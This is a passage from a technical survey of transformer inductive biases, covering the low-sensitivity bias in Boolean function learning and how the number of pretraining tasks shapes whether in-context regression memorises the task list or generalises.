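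In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) come closer to testing that choice by asking language models for hypotheses that explain a set of observations, then scoring whether each hypothesis is correct and whether it is among the simplest. The models managed simple scenarios but had trouble with complex ones and with producing hypotheses that were both correct and simple. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers did not solve this. A model that reliably preferred the simplest explanation would have done better, but these models may have failed to find that explanation rather than rejected it.

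### A test that would separate the measures

An experiment could separate the measures by using contexts that fit two functions, each simpler by a different measure. XOR of two bits uses fewer inputs than majority of three, but has a higher average sensitivity. The shortest formula using only AND, OR and NOT mentions inputs four times for XOR and five times for majority, so formula length and number of inputs both favor XOR in this pair. Pairing XOR with the AND of three bits separates those two measures, because AND uses more inputs but its formula mentions them only three times.

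| Functions that fit the context | Choice if few inputs matter | Choice if low sensitivity matters | Choice if formula length matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two, majority of three | XOR | Majority | XOR |
| XOR of two, AND of three | XOR | AND | AND |

Each measure predicts a different pair of choices. XOR on bits 1 and 2 and majority on bits 3, 4 and 5 both fit the examples 10110 → 1, 11010 → 0 and 00100 → 0. They differ on the query 10000, where XOR gives 1 and majority gives 0. Nearest neighbours could also produce answers that match majority, but could not easily produce answers that match XOR.

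The two functions being compared should use separate bits. Psychologists have long used categories built from three two-valued features, such as shape, size and line type. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes a replication with human participants in which one category follows XOR of two features. A test that compared XOR of the first two features with majority of all three would fail. The two functions agree only on 000, 001, 011 and 101, and OR of the first two features, which is simpler than either, also fits those four examples.

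The experimenter would also have to check that the model can learn each function from examples that rule out the other, and vary the positions of the relevant bits. XOR is a poor choice for a transformer trained from scratch because the transformer does not learn it through ordinary training. Copying one bit and taking the AND of three would work better, since both are conjunctions, which transformers learn perfectly. Copying uses fewer inputs and a shorter formula, while AND has lower sensitivity. With ten inputs, there are 10 copying functions and 120 ANDs of three unnegated inputs, so training would have to sample all 130 equally often. If the examples in a prompt then fit only one function of each kind, the ideal prediction would be 0.5 on any input where the two functions differ, and any consistent departure would have to come from the network or its training.

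No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run this kind of test on small transformers or current language models. Researchers also disagree about how to measure simplicity. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that average sensitivity fails to capture the simplicity of language models and is hard to extend to real-valued functions. It instead defines a simple Boolean function as one that depends on only a few variables.

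## The bias of transformer training towards low-sensitivity functions

Weight training has its own bias towards functions of low average sensitivity, and the failure on XOR seems to have arisen there. To study this bias, researchers train a transformer on one Boolean function at a time and examine its outputs where the training data don't determine the answer.

### Networks with random weights

Bhattamishra and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on sparse functions, looked for this bias in untrained transformers. They sampled many transformers with random weights, each of which computes some Boolean function, and measured each function's average sensitivity divided by the length of the string. On this scale, parity scores 1, and a function picked at random from all Boolean functions scores about 0.5. They used encoders, in which every position receives information from the whole string, and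 compared them with LSTMs, mostly on strings of 20 bits.

When the weights were drawn from a wide range, such as −10 to 10, most transformers had a sensitivity close to zero. LSTMs had higher sensitivity, though still below 0.5. With the smaller random weights normally used to start training, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower. Extra layers made transformers more sensitive, but even with 12 layers their sensitivities were far more skewed towards low values than those of recurrent networks with one layer.

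Parity shows the difference most clearly. A function picked at random from all functions of five bits is parity less than once in two billion tries. Among 10 million small LSTMs with random weights, about one in 30,000 computed parity, while none of 10 million transformers did.

These frequencies act like a prior. A learner that drew random weights until a network fitted the training data would pick each function that fits in proportion to how often random weights produce it. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite earlier evidence that gradient descent finds functions with roughly these probabilities in a range of architectures.

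### Sensitivity during and after training

To see which functions gradient descent finds, researchers trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels, which gave no information about how to label other strings. Both kinds of network learned increasingly sensitive functions during training, but once they fitted every label, the transformers' functions were much less sensitive than the LSTMs'.

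Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained the networks to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and measured sensitivity by replacing one word at a time with a random one. Sensitivity again rose during training, but this time the transformers did not end up less sensitive than the LSTMs. *Trapped by simplicity* cites a later paper by Vasudeva and colleagues, *Transformers learn low sensitivity functions*, as further theoretical and empirical evidence for the bias.

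Bhattamishra and colleagues then tested functions with few relevant inputs. They sometimes corrupted a share of the training labels but kept all the test labels correct.

| Task | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | Struggle even to fit the data | Learn it |
| Parity of 4 bits out of 40 | Learn it | Fit the data, near chance on new strings |
| The same, 5–20% wrong labels | Learn it | Fit the data, near chance on new strings |
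| Random functions of 5 bits out of 50, 10% wrong labels | Learn all ten tested | Mostly below 75% on new strings |

The sensitivity bias does not seem to explain the whole table, even though it favours the parity of four bits, which has a sensitivity of 4, over the parity of 40 bits, which has 40. Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the bias does not directly explain success on sparse functions, and a calculation supports them. Suppose 3,000 of 30,000 labels are wrong, and a network memorises those strings but computes the right function everywhere else. Each exception changes the sensitivity only at that string and its 40 neighbours, out of about a trillion strings, so together the exceptions add less than a millionth to the average sensitivity. A preference for low average sensitivity would therefore do almost nothing to stop a network memorising wrong labels. However, the LSTMs that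 memorised them became much more sensitive than the target function, so in practice networks may be unable to memorise exceptions without changing their outputs on other strings.

The transformers overfitted in every run when trained on only 1,000 examples of the four-bit parity, and they did not learn a parity of five bits out of 100. On similar tasks with strings of varying length, they had no advantage over the LSTMs.

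### Why sensitive functions need sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, traced the bias to the architecture. A transformer can represent parity, so suitable weights exist. Hahn and Rofin's argument about why parity is hard to learn concerns the region of parameter space around those weights.

An attention head outputs a weighted average over positions. In a string of $n$ bits, flipping one bit usually changes that average by only about $1/n$. A head can concentrate on a single position, which is how a transformer copies the first bit, but then the other bits have little influence on the head's output. For parity, flipping any bit reverses the answer, so the transformer must magnify these small changes.

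Layer normalisation can turn a small change in its input into a large change in its output, because it subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. For example, it maps $(5.00, 5.02)$ to $(-1, 1)$. If a flipped bit adds 0.04 to the first entry, the vector becomes $(5.04, 5.02)$ and the output becomes $(1, -1)$. The output reverses only because the two entries were almost equal.

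Hahn and Rofin prove that this magnification is unavoidable. Let $s_n$ be the average sensitivity on strings of length $n$, let $H$ be the number of attention heads, and let $B$ be the product over layers of the largest magnification in each. Then

$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}[B^2]\;\ge\;\frac{s_n}{\sqrt{n\log n}}-\frac{H}{n}$$

where $C$ grows with the size of the weights. For parity $s_n=n$, so the right-hand side grows almost as fast as $\sqrt n$, and longer strings require larger weights or more magnification. For copying one bit, $s_n=1$ and the bound demands nothing.

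A random change to the weights will usually destroy the near-equality, and the network then computes a much less sensitive function. Suppose a slight change to the weights adds 1 to the first entry in the example. The vector is then $(6.00, 5.02)$, or $(6.04, 5.02)$ with the bit flipped. Both give $(1,-1)$, so flipping the bit no longer changes the result.

The second theorem turns this into a statement about the loss. Let $L_{\rho,n}$ be the average squared change in the output after a random weight change of size $\rho$. For a network whose outputs are exactly $1$ or $-1$,

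$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}L_{\rho,n}\;\ge\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{s_n}{n}-\delta$$

where $\delta$ shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. For parity the bound is close to 1, which is the error of a network that always answers 0. However small the change to the weights, it ruins the network on long enough strings. Weights that compute parity therefore lie in a sharp minimum, a point where the loss is low but rises steeply in nearly every direction. For copying, sparse parities and majority, $s_n/n$ goes to zero and the theorem predicts no such steepness.

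Gradient descent tends to settle in flatter minima, so this would explain the trouble with parity and the low sensitivity of functions that transformers complete on their own. It would also explain why transformers that learn parity on short strings fail on longer ones, since a slight error in the weights has a larger effect on longer strings. Writing out intermediate results removes the difficulty. If the network outputs the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit.

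Hahn and Rofin ran experiments that fit the theory. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. The minima for parity got steadily sharper as the strings got longer, while those for majority, copying and averaging were orders of magnitude flatter and changed little. On parity of 25 bits, the loss fell to zero exactly when sharpness jumped. In another test, they trained transformers on 128 to 512 of the 1,024 strings of ten bits, labelled by random functions, and recorded how the networks labelled the rest. The functions completed this way were less sensitive than the originals. New transformers trained on all 1,024 strings also reached flatter minima for the completed functions than for the originals.

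The theorems cover encoders with very long inputs and a single output. They describe the loss around a solution, but not how training reaches it.

### Inputs at which no single flip matters

A function's average sensitivity can hide large differences between strings. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) counts the strings whose label no single bit flip can change. Parity has none, and neither does the function that copies the first bit, since flipping that bit always changes the output. Majority has exponentially many, because most strings are not close to a tie.

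They prove that a transformer with random weights has, with probability one, at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

such strings once the length $N$ is large enough, where $D$ is the width of the network and $L$ the number of layers. A completely random Boolean function has even one such string with a probability of only about 0.63, so this is a real bias and not a matter of counting functions. It follows that random weights almost never give a network that computes parity or copying at all lengths.

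Surprisingly, the theorem excludes copying but permits majority, even though copying has an average sensitivity of 1 on 100 bits and majority about 8. Kövér and colleagues acknowledge that transformers learn to copy the first bit reliably at practical lengths, including in their own experiments with 100-bit strings, and stress that the theory applies only to sufficiently long inputs. For a width of 256 and four layers, the formula gives about $N^{27}$, which is more than the total number of strings until $N$ passes 200, so the theorem's claim cannot hold for shorter strings.

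That proof assumes a layer normalisation that can magnify without limit. Real transformers add a small constant to the denominator, which caps the magnification. Kövér and colleagues show that, with this cap, any fixed transformer required to answer with a minimum level of confidence fails on every non-constant function once inputs are long enough. Transformers are still useful at the lengths where people use them, so a proof about arbitrarily long inputs is by itself weak evidence about which functions training can find.

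The argument from random weights to trained ones is also incomplete. Kövér and colleagues support it with theoretical work that links how well a network generalises to the share of weight settings that fit the target function, and with experiments in which trained transformers were still biased towards low sensitivity. But training can find some functions at practical lengths, as it does with copying, even if the theory implies that the share of weight settings that fit them shrinks to zero as length grows.

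### When the input bits are noisy

The bias can make a transformer learn the wrong function when the training inputs contain errors. *Trapped by simplicity* labelled each string correctly, then flipped each of its bits with probability $p$ before training the network on it, and tested the network on clean strings.

Noise can change which prediction is best. Suppose each input bit is flipped with probability $p=0.3$ and the target is the AND of three bits. If the noisy input is 111, the clean string was 111 with probability only $0.7^3=0.34$, and for any other noisy input that probability is even lower. The best prediction is therefore always 0, and a network that minimises its training loss will learn a constant function. For the majority of three bits, the best prediction under the same noise still agrees with the true function. For example, if the noisy input is 110, the clean majority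 was 1 with probability 0.62.

Parity and majorities of an odd number of bits have this property, and transformers did well on them. On three sparse majority tasks with modest noise, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs. But most functions are more like AND. For random functions of many bits, the researchers prove that the best predictor on noisy strings is, on average, less sensitive than the true function. At $p=0.2$, their formula gives a sensitivity of about 0.34 per bit for the best predictor, compared with 0.5 for the true function.

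They then trained transformers on 3,200 random functions of ten bits, with five to seven relevant bits and flip rates of up to 30%. The networks came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings, but did worse on clean ones as the sensitivity of the best predictor for noisy strings fell further below that of the true function. This correlation does not isolate a bias towards low sensitivity because, as the researchers point out, the two functions' accuracy on noisy strings also diverges as the sensitivity gap grows, so any learner that minimises its loss would move away from the true function.

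A controlled test came closer to isolating the bias. The function had eight relevant bits and output 1 when exactly three or four of them were 1, and each bit was flipped with probability $p=0.2$. The best predictor from the noisy bits also outputs 1 when two of them are 1, because the clean string then had three or four ones with probability 0.52. By direct calculation, this change lowers the average sensitivity from 3.5 to 2.6 but reduces the error rate on noisy inputs by only 0.4 percentage points. Transformers learned this simpler function. LSTMs learned neither function, because they memorised the training data. When the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity, transformers could learn the true function, but only for a narrow range of the term's strength. Because the loss itself very slightly favours the simpler function, the result is good but not perfect evidence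 that the bias led transformers to learn it.

The damage needs a lot of noise. Below a flip rate of about 10%, the best predictor was usually the true function itself.

### Noisy labels and other tasks

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with feedforward networks on parities in which about half of the bits matter and some labels are wrong. The transformers coped better with wrong labels but struggled with longer parities, even with plenty of data. Feedforward networks overfitted more easily but improved steadily as the data grew. More distinct examples could even hurt the transformers, which did better with 8,000 examples than with 240,000, although the run with more data also had a wider network and twice as many training steps. Training accuracy stayed low in that run too, so the larger dataset had slowed learning rather than caused overfitting.

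This agrees with the earlier comparisons with LSTMs, but it is weaker evidence about architecture. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters, and only they were trained with dropout and weight decay, two standard protections against overfitting. Some of their robustness to wrong labels could come from these protections.

Small changes to a transformer's architecture can alter its biases considerably. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the activation functions and softmax with curves fitted to one task, then froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch. On four-digit addition and nested modular arithmetic, the new networks learned two to three times faster. Architectures fitted to one such task rarely helped on another, and many did worse than the standard design. On ordinary text, the gains were small but carried over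 between datasets.

In modular addition, changing either number always changes the answer, just as flipping a bit always changes parity. A bias towards low sensitivity therefore plausibly makes such tasks harder to learn. The reported comparisons measure accuracy and learning speed but not sensitivity, so they cannot establish that the fitted curves worked by weakening this bias.

### From the whole prompt to the inferred function

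An in-context learner computes one function $G(C,x)$ of the whole prompt, where $C$ is the context and $x$ is the query. Holding $C$ fixed gives the function it infers from that context, $f_C(x)=G(C,x)$. A bias in weight training acts on $G$, whereas an in-context simplicity preference concerns $f_C$.

The average sensitivity of $G$ is the sum of two parts, one from flips in the context and one from flips in the query. Only the second part measures the inferred functions. Parity shows how the two can come apart. Suppose the context is always $100\to a$, $010\to b$, $001\to c$, and the task is some parity of three bits. The correct answer is

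$$G=a x_1+b x_2+c x_3 \bmod 2$$

On the query 111, flipping any one label reverses the answer, because it changes which parity the context describes. Averaged over labels and queries, 1.5 of the three label flips and 1.5 of the three query-bit flips change the answer, for a total sensitivity of 3. A learner that ignored the context and always returned the parity of all three query bits would have the same total sensitivity, but its inferred functions would be twice as sensitive to the query bits.

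Lower sensitivity over the whole prompt can even accompany more complex inferred functions. If the task is to copy one of eight bits, and the context strings are 00001111, 00110011 and 01010101, their three labels give the position of that bit in binary.

| Learner | Label flips that matter | Query flips that matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers which parity of three bits applies | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
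| Always returns the parity of all three bits | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Infers which of eight bits to copy | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Always returns the XOR of the first two bits | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Training would rule out the learners that ignore the context, since they get most tasks wrong. But if training allowed both the XOR learner and the copying learner, a bias towards low sensitivity over the whole prompt would favour the XOR learner, even though XOR is a more sensitive function than copying.

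Where the bias does affect in-context learning, it may limit which kinds of task a network can learn at all. Suppose a context has $n$ random strings of $n$ bits, just enough to determine a parity. After about half of all single-bit flips in those strings, the strings still determine a parity, and a quarter of these flips reverse the answer to the query. So at least one flip in eight matters, however long the prompt, and the sensitivity of $G$ grows in proportion to the prompt's length, as it does for ordinary parity. If the theorem of Hahn and Rofin held for such prompts, a network that solved them would lie in a sharp minimum. This might help explain why transformers failed to learn parities in context, but it is a conjecture, because the theorem covers encoders, and in networks that learn from prompts each position usually receives information only from earlier positions. A network that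 has failed to learn parity also guesses at random rather than choosing a simpler function that fits the examples. The slow training on high-frequency mixtures may be a similar obstacle to learning.

A direct test would fix a context, query every possible string and compute the sensitivity of the resulting predictions. The experiments of Bhattamishra and colleagues, Hahn and Rofin, and Kövér and colleagues are not such a test, because each trained network stores a single function in its weights.

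Low sensitivity in such a test would show a bias only if it were lower than the sensitivity of the posterior mean on the same contexts. An ideal learner that starts with all 256 functions of three bits equally likely has no preference for simple functions, but it predicts 0.5 for every string it has not seen. Flipping a bit that turns one unseen string into another therefore does not change its prediction.

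## Training on a limited number of tasks

The effect of a training bias on in-context learning is easier to see when two procedures both do well in training but only one minimises the training loss. Experimenters can create this situation by limiting task diversity, the number of distinct functions used in pretraining. If the functions come from a fixed list, a network can lower its loss by learning the list. It can instead learn a general method that also works for functions outside the list, in which case its in-context prior differs from the pretraining task distribution.

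### Predicting from a list

Suppose the experimenter draws $M$ weight vectors once and picks one of them at random for each training sequence, with fresh inputs and noise of variance $s$. Bayes' rule gives every other vector a probability of zero, so the posterior mean is an average of the listed vectors:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\,w_i,\qquad \pi_i\propto e^{-E_i/2s},\qquad E_i=\sum_j\big(y_j-w_i^\top x_j\big)^2$$

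The finite-task predictor gives each vector in its finite set a weight $\pi_i$ that falls quickly as the vector's squared error $E_i$ on the examples grows. The weights add up to one. Ridge regression, the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior, instead treats every vector as possible.

In the earlier example, $x=(3,4)$ and $y=5$ with noise variance 0.25. If the task list contains the three vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, they predict 3, 4 and 7, with squared errors of 4, 1 and 4. The second vector gets 99.5% of the weight, and the finite-task predictor uses the weighted average, $(0.005, 0.998)$. Ridge regression uses $(0.594, 0.792)$.

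Which predictor is more accurate depends on whether the true weights are on the list. If they are $(-1,2)$, which also fit the example but are not on the list, more data only raises the probability that the finite-task predictor assigns to $(0,1)$, the nearest vector on its list. Its squared error on new inputs stays at 2, while ridge regression's falls to zero. When the true weights are on the list, the finite-task predictor does better because choosing among three vectors requires less data than estimating two numbers.

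### Where more data changes direction

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of vectors on the list of training tasks. The functions had 8 inputs, each sequence had 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25. The base network had 8 layers and hidden vectors of 128 numbers. It trained for 500,000 steps of 256 sequences, or 128 million sequences in total, so each vector on a list of 32,768 appeared about 3,900 times.

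With up to about 64 vectors in the training list, the network's error matched that of the finite-task predictor, so it did very well on listed vectors and badly on new ones. With longer lists, it approached ridge regression. Some convergence is inevitable because a long enough list resembles the Gaussian distribution it came from, but the network approached ridge regression much faster than the finite-task predictor did as the list grew. The network was far more accurate than the finite-task predictor on new vectors and somewhat less accurate on listed ones, so it had not minimised its training loss.

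Too little training does not seem to explain this. If it did, more data should move the network towards the finite-task predictor however long the list is. Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the batch size and, in separate runs, doubled the number of steps. Below a threshold between $2^{14}$ (16,384) and $2^{15}$ (32,768) vectors, more data made the predictions more like those of the finite-task predictor and less like ridge regression. Above the threshold, more data brought the predictions closer to ridge regression on both listed and new vectors.

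Generalisation begins well below this threshold. In another test, the true weights lay halfway between two listed vectors. A network trained on 1,024 vectors already beat the finite-task predictor on this test, but only a network trained on $2^{15}$ vectors did as well as ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues replaced each listed vector with a Gaussian cloud around it, chose the cloud size that gave the lowest error on new vectors, and computed the posterior mean. The network still did better than this estimator, so these results can't be explained by the network using a smoothed version of the list.

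When the list was drawn from a Laplace distribution instead of a bell curve, networks above the threshold matched the ideal predictor for that distribution. So the networks generalise from the listed vectors to the smooth distribution behind them, rather than simply falling back on ridge regression. If a context fits both a long listed vector and a short unlisted one, the finite-task predictor uses the listed vector, while ridge regression favours small weights. A network above the threshold also favours small weights when the list comes from a bell curve, because it has learned a preference that is present in the bell curve but absent from the list.

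Theory about nearly optimal training does not predict this success. Li and Teng's bound gives no guarantee for new weight vectors, because those vectors have zero probability in training.

Several changes to the set-up moved the threshold:

| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Base network, 8 inputs | Between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ vectors |
| Small network (4 layers, hidden vectors of 64) | About $2^{11.5}$ |
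| More weight decay | Lower, but with larger errors |
| Longer hidden vectors | Higher for the small network, unchanged for the base network |
| More layers | Higher for the small network |
| 8, 16 and 32 inputs (12-layer network) | About $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ |

The threshold grew roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, although the number of vectors needed to cover all directions evenly grows exponentially. With about a million vectors on the list, the network stayed close to ridge regression at every input size, while the finite-task predictor moved further from it as the number of inputs increased.

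### Whether the list fits in the network

A list of $2^{15}$ vectors with 8 entries each contains 262,144 numbers. The base network's layers have roughly 1.6 million weights, about six for every number on the list, so a simple lack of storage does not explain why the network used ridge regression.

Size does matter, though. The base network's layers have eight times as many weights as the small network's, and its threshold is also about eight times as high. But this proportion breaks down for larger networks. The 12-layer network has about 9.4 million weights in its layers, and with 8 inputs its threshold was no higher than the base network's. With 32 inputs, the same network's threshold corresponds to a list of about 2.1 million numbers, 16 times as many as with 8 inputs. It therefore probably had storage to spare in the 8-input case. (It also trained with a lower learning rate than the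 base network, so comparing the two is not entirely fair.)

Besides storing the listed vectors, the finite-task predictor has to compare each one with the context in a single forward pass. If the base network's feedforward layers have the usual width, they contain 4,096 units in total, so the network cannot assign one unit to each of 32,768 vectors. It could still approximate the calculation, for example by grouping similar vectors, but that is presumably harder to learn.

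### Trading loss against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* proposes that training balances a predictor's loss against its complexity. It describes a network's output as a weighted average of two predictors. One is the finite-task predictor, and the other is the general predictor, which is ideal for the distribution behind the list. The weight on the finite-task predictor is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, where

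$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{list}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)$$

$N$ is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the finite-task predictor's average training loss is than the other predictor's. The second term comes from the prior over predictors, which gives less probability to longer programs. $K_{\text{list}}$ and $K_{\text{gen}}$ are the program lengths of the two predictors. The researchers fit the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the trained networks.

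The first term measures evidence. A perfect Bayesian learner would gain the same amount from every step, so its evidence would grow in proportion to the number of steps, $N$. A neural network's loss typically falls as a power of the training time, $n^{-\alpha}$, and summing this over $N$ steps gives evidence proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0.5$, four times as much training provides only twice the evidence.

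The researchers estimate each predictor's program length by compressing its Python code. They remove the comments, add any table of numbers the code needs, compress the result with four standard programs, and use the smallest file size as the estimate. A list of random vectors barely compresses, so $K_{\text{list}}$ grows almost in proportion to the list's length. At 32 bits per number, 4,096 vectors with 8 entries each take up about 131,000 bytes, while ridge regression needs only a few lines of code.

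The researchers tested the formula on three kinds of task, with between 4 and 4,096 tasks in training:

- Balls and urns. Each urn holds a random mixture of 8 to 16 types of ball, and the network predicts the next ball from those drawn so far. The general predictor adds one to each count, as in the formula for Markov chains.
- Linear regression, with less noise than Raventós and colleagues used.
- Classification. The prompt shows noisy items with their labels, then another noisy version of one of those items. The general predictor copies the label from the most similar items in the prompt. The finite-task predictor ignores the prompt's labels and recalls the label it learned in training.

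They fitted the three constants separately for each combination of settings, such as context length and network width, and held out a fifth of the list lengths and training times. Across the 72 combinations, the formula matched the networks' predictions with an average $R^2$ of 0.97 in regression, agreement of 0.92 in classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. All three constants were necessary. Without $\alpha$, the formula predicts that networks will memorise the list much too quickly, and without $\beta$, it penalises complexity much too heavily.

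The formula fits very well for so few constants, but it does not cover the start of training, when networks resemble neither predictor. The measure of complexity also failed in three classification settings when the list was short. The compressed files for the two predictors were about equally large, yet the networks strongly favoured recalling the list. The researchers restored the fit by multiplying the size of the general predictor's code by five. File size is therefore an unreliable guide to what is hard for a transformer to learn.

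The fitted $\beta$ fell as the feedforward layers got wider, which means that wider networks had a smaller penalty for complexity and relied more on the list. This agrees with the higher thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found when they enlarged their small network.

### Generalisation that fades

Early in training, the evidence term is small and the complexity term gives nearly all the weight to the general predictor. The evidence keeps growing while the complexity penalty stays fixed, so the finite-task predictor eventually takes over. A network can thus do well on new functions for a while and then get worse at them, which researchers call transient generalisation. Writing $\Delta K$ for the whole complexity term, the two predictors have equal weight at

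$$N^*=\left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Suppose $\alpha=0.5$, so the exponent is 2. If doubling the list doubles the complexity term, the switch takes four times as long. If doubling the list also halves the finite-task predictor's advantage in loss, the switch takes 16 times as long. For a long list, the switch may not happen within any practical amount of training, and an experimenter would see a threshold.

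The switch took much longer with more urns. The researchers trained on up to 128 urns for 100,000 steps, but used 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512. Networks trained at a constant learning rate also tended to level off before reaching the finite-task predictor, and the formula does not predict this levelling off. Lowering the learning rate during training brought some networks closer to the predicted curve, but in regression this worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000.

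Raventós and colleagues saw the same rise and fall below their threshold. The small network's predictions first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. For lists of up to 1,024 vectors, the number of steps before the turning point grew in proportion to $M^{0.47}$. By that rule, a list four times as long should delay it by a factor of only 1.9. But with more than 1,024 vectors there was no turning point, even after 2 million steps. Raventós and colleagues take this break as evidence that training proceeds differently with longer lists, not just more slowly. They acknowledge that this evidence is weakened because they lowered the learning rate to zero over the run, so a late move away from ridge regression would have been slow in any case.

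*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* disputes the claim that networks above the threshold only get closer to ridge regression. Its regression networks, trained on 256 and 512 vectors, approached both predictors during training, but the finite-task predictor faster. Errors unrelated to either predictor add equally to both squared distances, so the faster approach indicates real movement towards the finite-task predictor. The result does not settle the dispute, because these networks were about as wide as the small network of Raventós and colleagues, which had a threshold near 2,900 vectors. If that threshold applies here, both papers predict movement towards the finite-task predictor at 256 or 512 vectors.

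### Stored Markov chains

Symbol sequences produce the same pattern with more than two competing methods. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 order-1 Markov chains with ten symbols. Four methods accounted for the networks' predictions:

| Evidence from the context | With stored chains | Without stored chains |
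|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of single symbols | Average the chains whose long-run frequencies match | Predict each symbol at its frequency in the context |
| Frequencies of symbol pairs | Average the chains whose transition probabilities match | Use order-1 counts |

Two tests distinguished the methods. Shuffling the context destroys the information in symbol pairs but leaves single-symbol frequencies unchanged, so it affects only predictions based on pairs. To detect stored chains, Park and colleagues gave the network a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equal number of random ones.

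After 839 training steps, networks trained on more than about 64 chains did almost as well on new chains as on familiar ones. With 128 chains, the error on new chains dropped sharply at around 600 steps and later rose again. Park and colleagues could predict such a rise without testing on new chains. They fitted a weighted average of the four methods to the network's predictions on familiar chains, and saw the weight shift from order-1 counts to stored chains. After this shift, they could also reconstruct the training chains' transition probabilities from the network's feedforward neurons, which they could not do while the network was using order-1 counts.

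When the hidden vectors were four times as long, the number of chains needed for order-1 counts to appear rose 16-fold, from $2^6$ to $2^{10}$. The number of weights in the layers also grew by a factor of about 16, so the threshold again grew in proportion to the network's size.

Park and colleagues changed the input so that each token stood for a transition between two symbols. The networks then skipped the phase of choosing among stored chains by their single-symbol frequencies. Matching transitions had become the easier method, although the chains were the same. The method that training finds first therefore depends on how the data are encoded, and a fixed measure of complexity based on program length would not capture this.

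With only two symbols, order-1 counts almost never dominated, even with 2,048 chains. Park and colleagues suggest that such chains are easy to store. The two methods may also hardly differ here, because a two-symbol chain has only two free probabilities, so 2,048 chains cover the possibilities densely.

### Generalisation without room for a list

In some networks, generalisation requires no preference at all. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated the error of a single linear-attention layer in the limit of many inputs. They measured how much larger the error is on new weight vectors than on those from training. With long contexts, plenty of training data and no label noise, this gap is

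$$\text{gap}=\begin{cases}1-M/d & \text{if } M<d\\ 0 & \text{if } M>d\end{cases}$$

on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. The transition comes when there are as many training vectors as inputs. An intuitive reason is that $M$ vectors span at most $M$ dimensions, so a new vector has on average a share $1-M/d$ of its squared length in directions that never mattered in training.

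The finite-task predictor closes the same gap far more slowly and needs a list that grows exponentially with $d$. A single linear-attention layer generalises because its architecture prevents it from reproducing this predictor. The layer learns little more than one $d\times d$ matrix and cannot pick out individual vectors.

Lu and colleagues then trained standard two-layer transformers on 20, 40 and 80 inputs. The gap again depended on the ratio of training vectors to inputs and approached zero when this ratio was somewhat below 1. Fewer than 20 vectors were therefore enough for 20 inputs, whereas the base network of Raventós and colleagues had a threshold above 16,000 with 8 inputs.

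Lu and colleagues' threshold is the point where new vectors are no harder than familiar ones, while Raventós and colleagues' is the point where the effect of more data reverses. The amount of training also differed enormously. For $d$ inputs, Lu and colleagues used $10d^2$ sequences, or 4,000 for 20 inputs, and repeated them until the training error settled. So there is no universal number of tasks that makes a transformer generalise, but both studies find that the number grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. Lu and colleagues note that some steps of their derivation are not rigorous, though simulations agree with the results. They also note that language models rarely see the same data twice.

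### A simplicity preference or slow training

Raventós and colleagues suggest that some implicit regularisation in training lets networks depart from the listed tasks. This would be a preference for simplicity that goes beyond the data, since the general predictor has a shorter program but a higher training loss than the finite-task predictor. Weight decay, an explicit penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold. This supports their suggestion, because an implicit preference of the same kind could have produced the threshold.

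The finite-task predictor, which relies on a list of the training tasks, is also slower to learn. A prior against long programs and a long search by gradient descent both delay the switch to this predictor, and both delay it more when the list is longer. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* assumes a prior that favours short programs and fits its strength to the data, so the good fit of its formula cannot distinguish between the two causes.

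For short and moderate lists, slow training explains much of the generalisation, since more training eventually undoes it. For long lists the evidence is mixed. Increasing the small network's training data eightfold did not move its threshold. Raventós and colleagues also averaged the weights of small networks trained on a list with those of networks trained on unlimited vectors. Above about $2^{13}$ vectors, the averaged network had nearly as low a loss as the originals, so both kinds of training had arrived in the same region of parameter space. A lasting preference for the general predictor would produce this result, but so would training on a long list that had not yet left the path that training on unlimited vectors follows.

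A compression account might cover both explanations. The prequential code length that a network minimises includes no charge for the learner itself, so on its own it favours the finite-task predictor however long the list is. The natural repair is to add the cost of writing down the list. For an ideal learner, this changes little at the scale of Raventós and colleagues' experiment. Treat both predictors as full probability models. The cost of learning a Gaussian weight vector from one sequence is on average

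$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2\det\big(I+X^\top X/s\big)\big]\approx 22\text{ bits}$$

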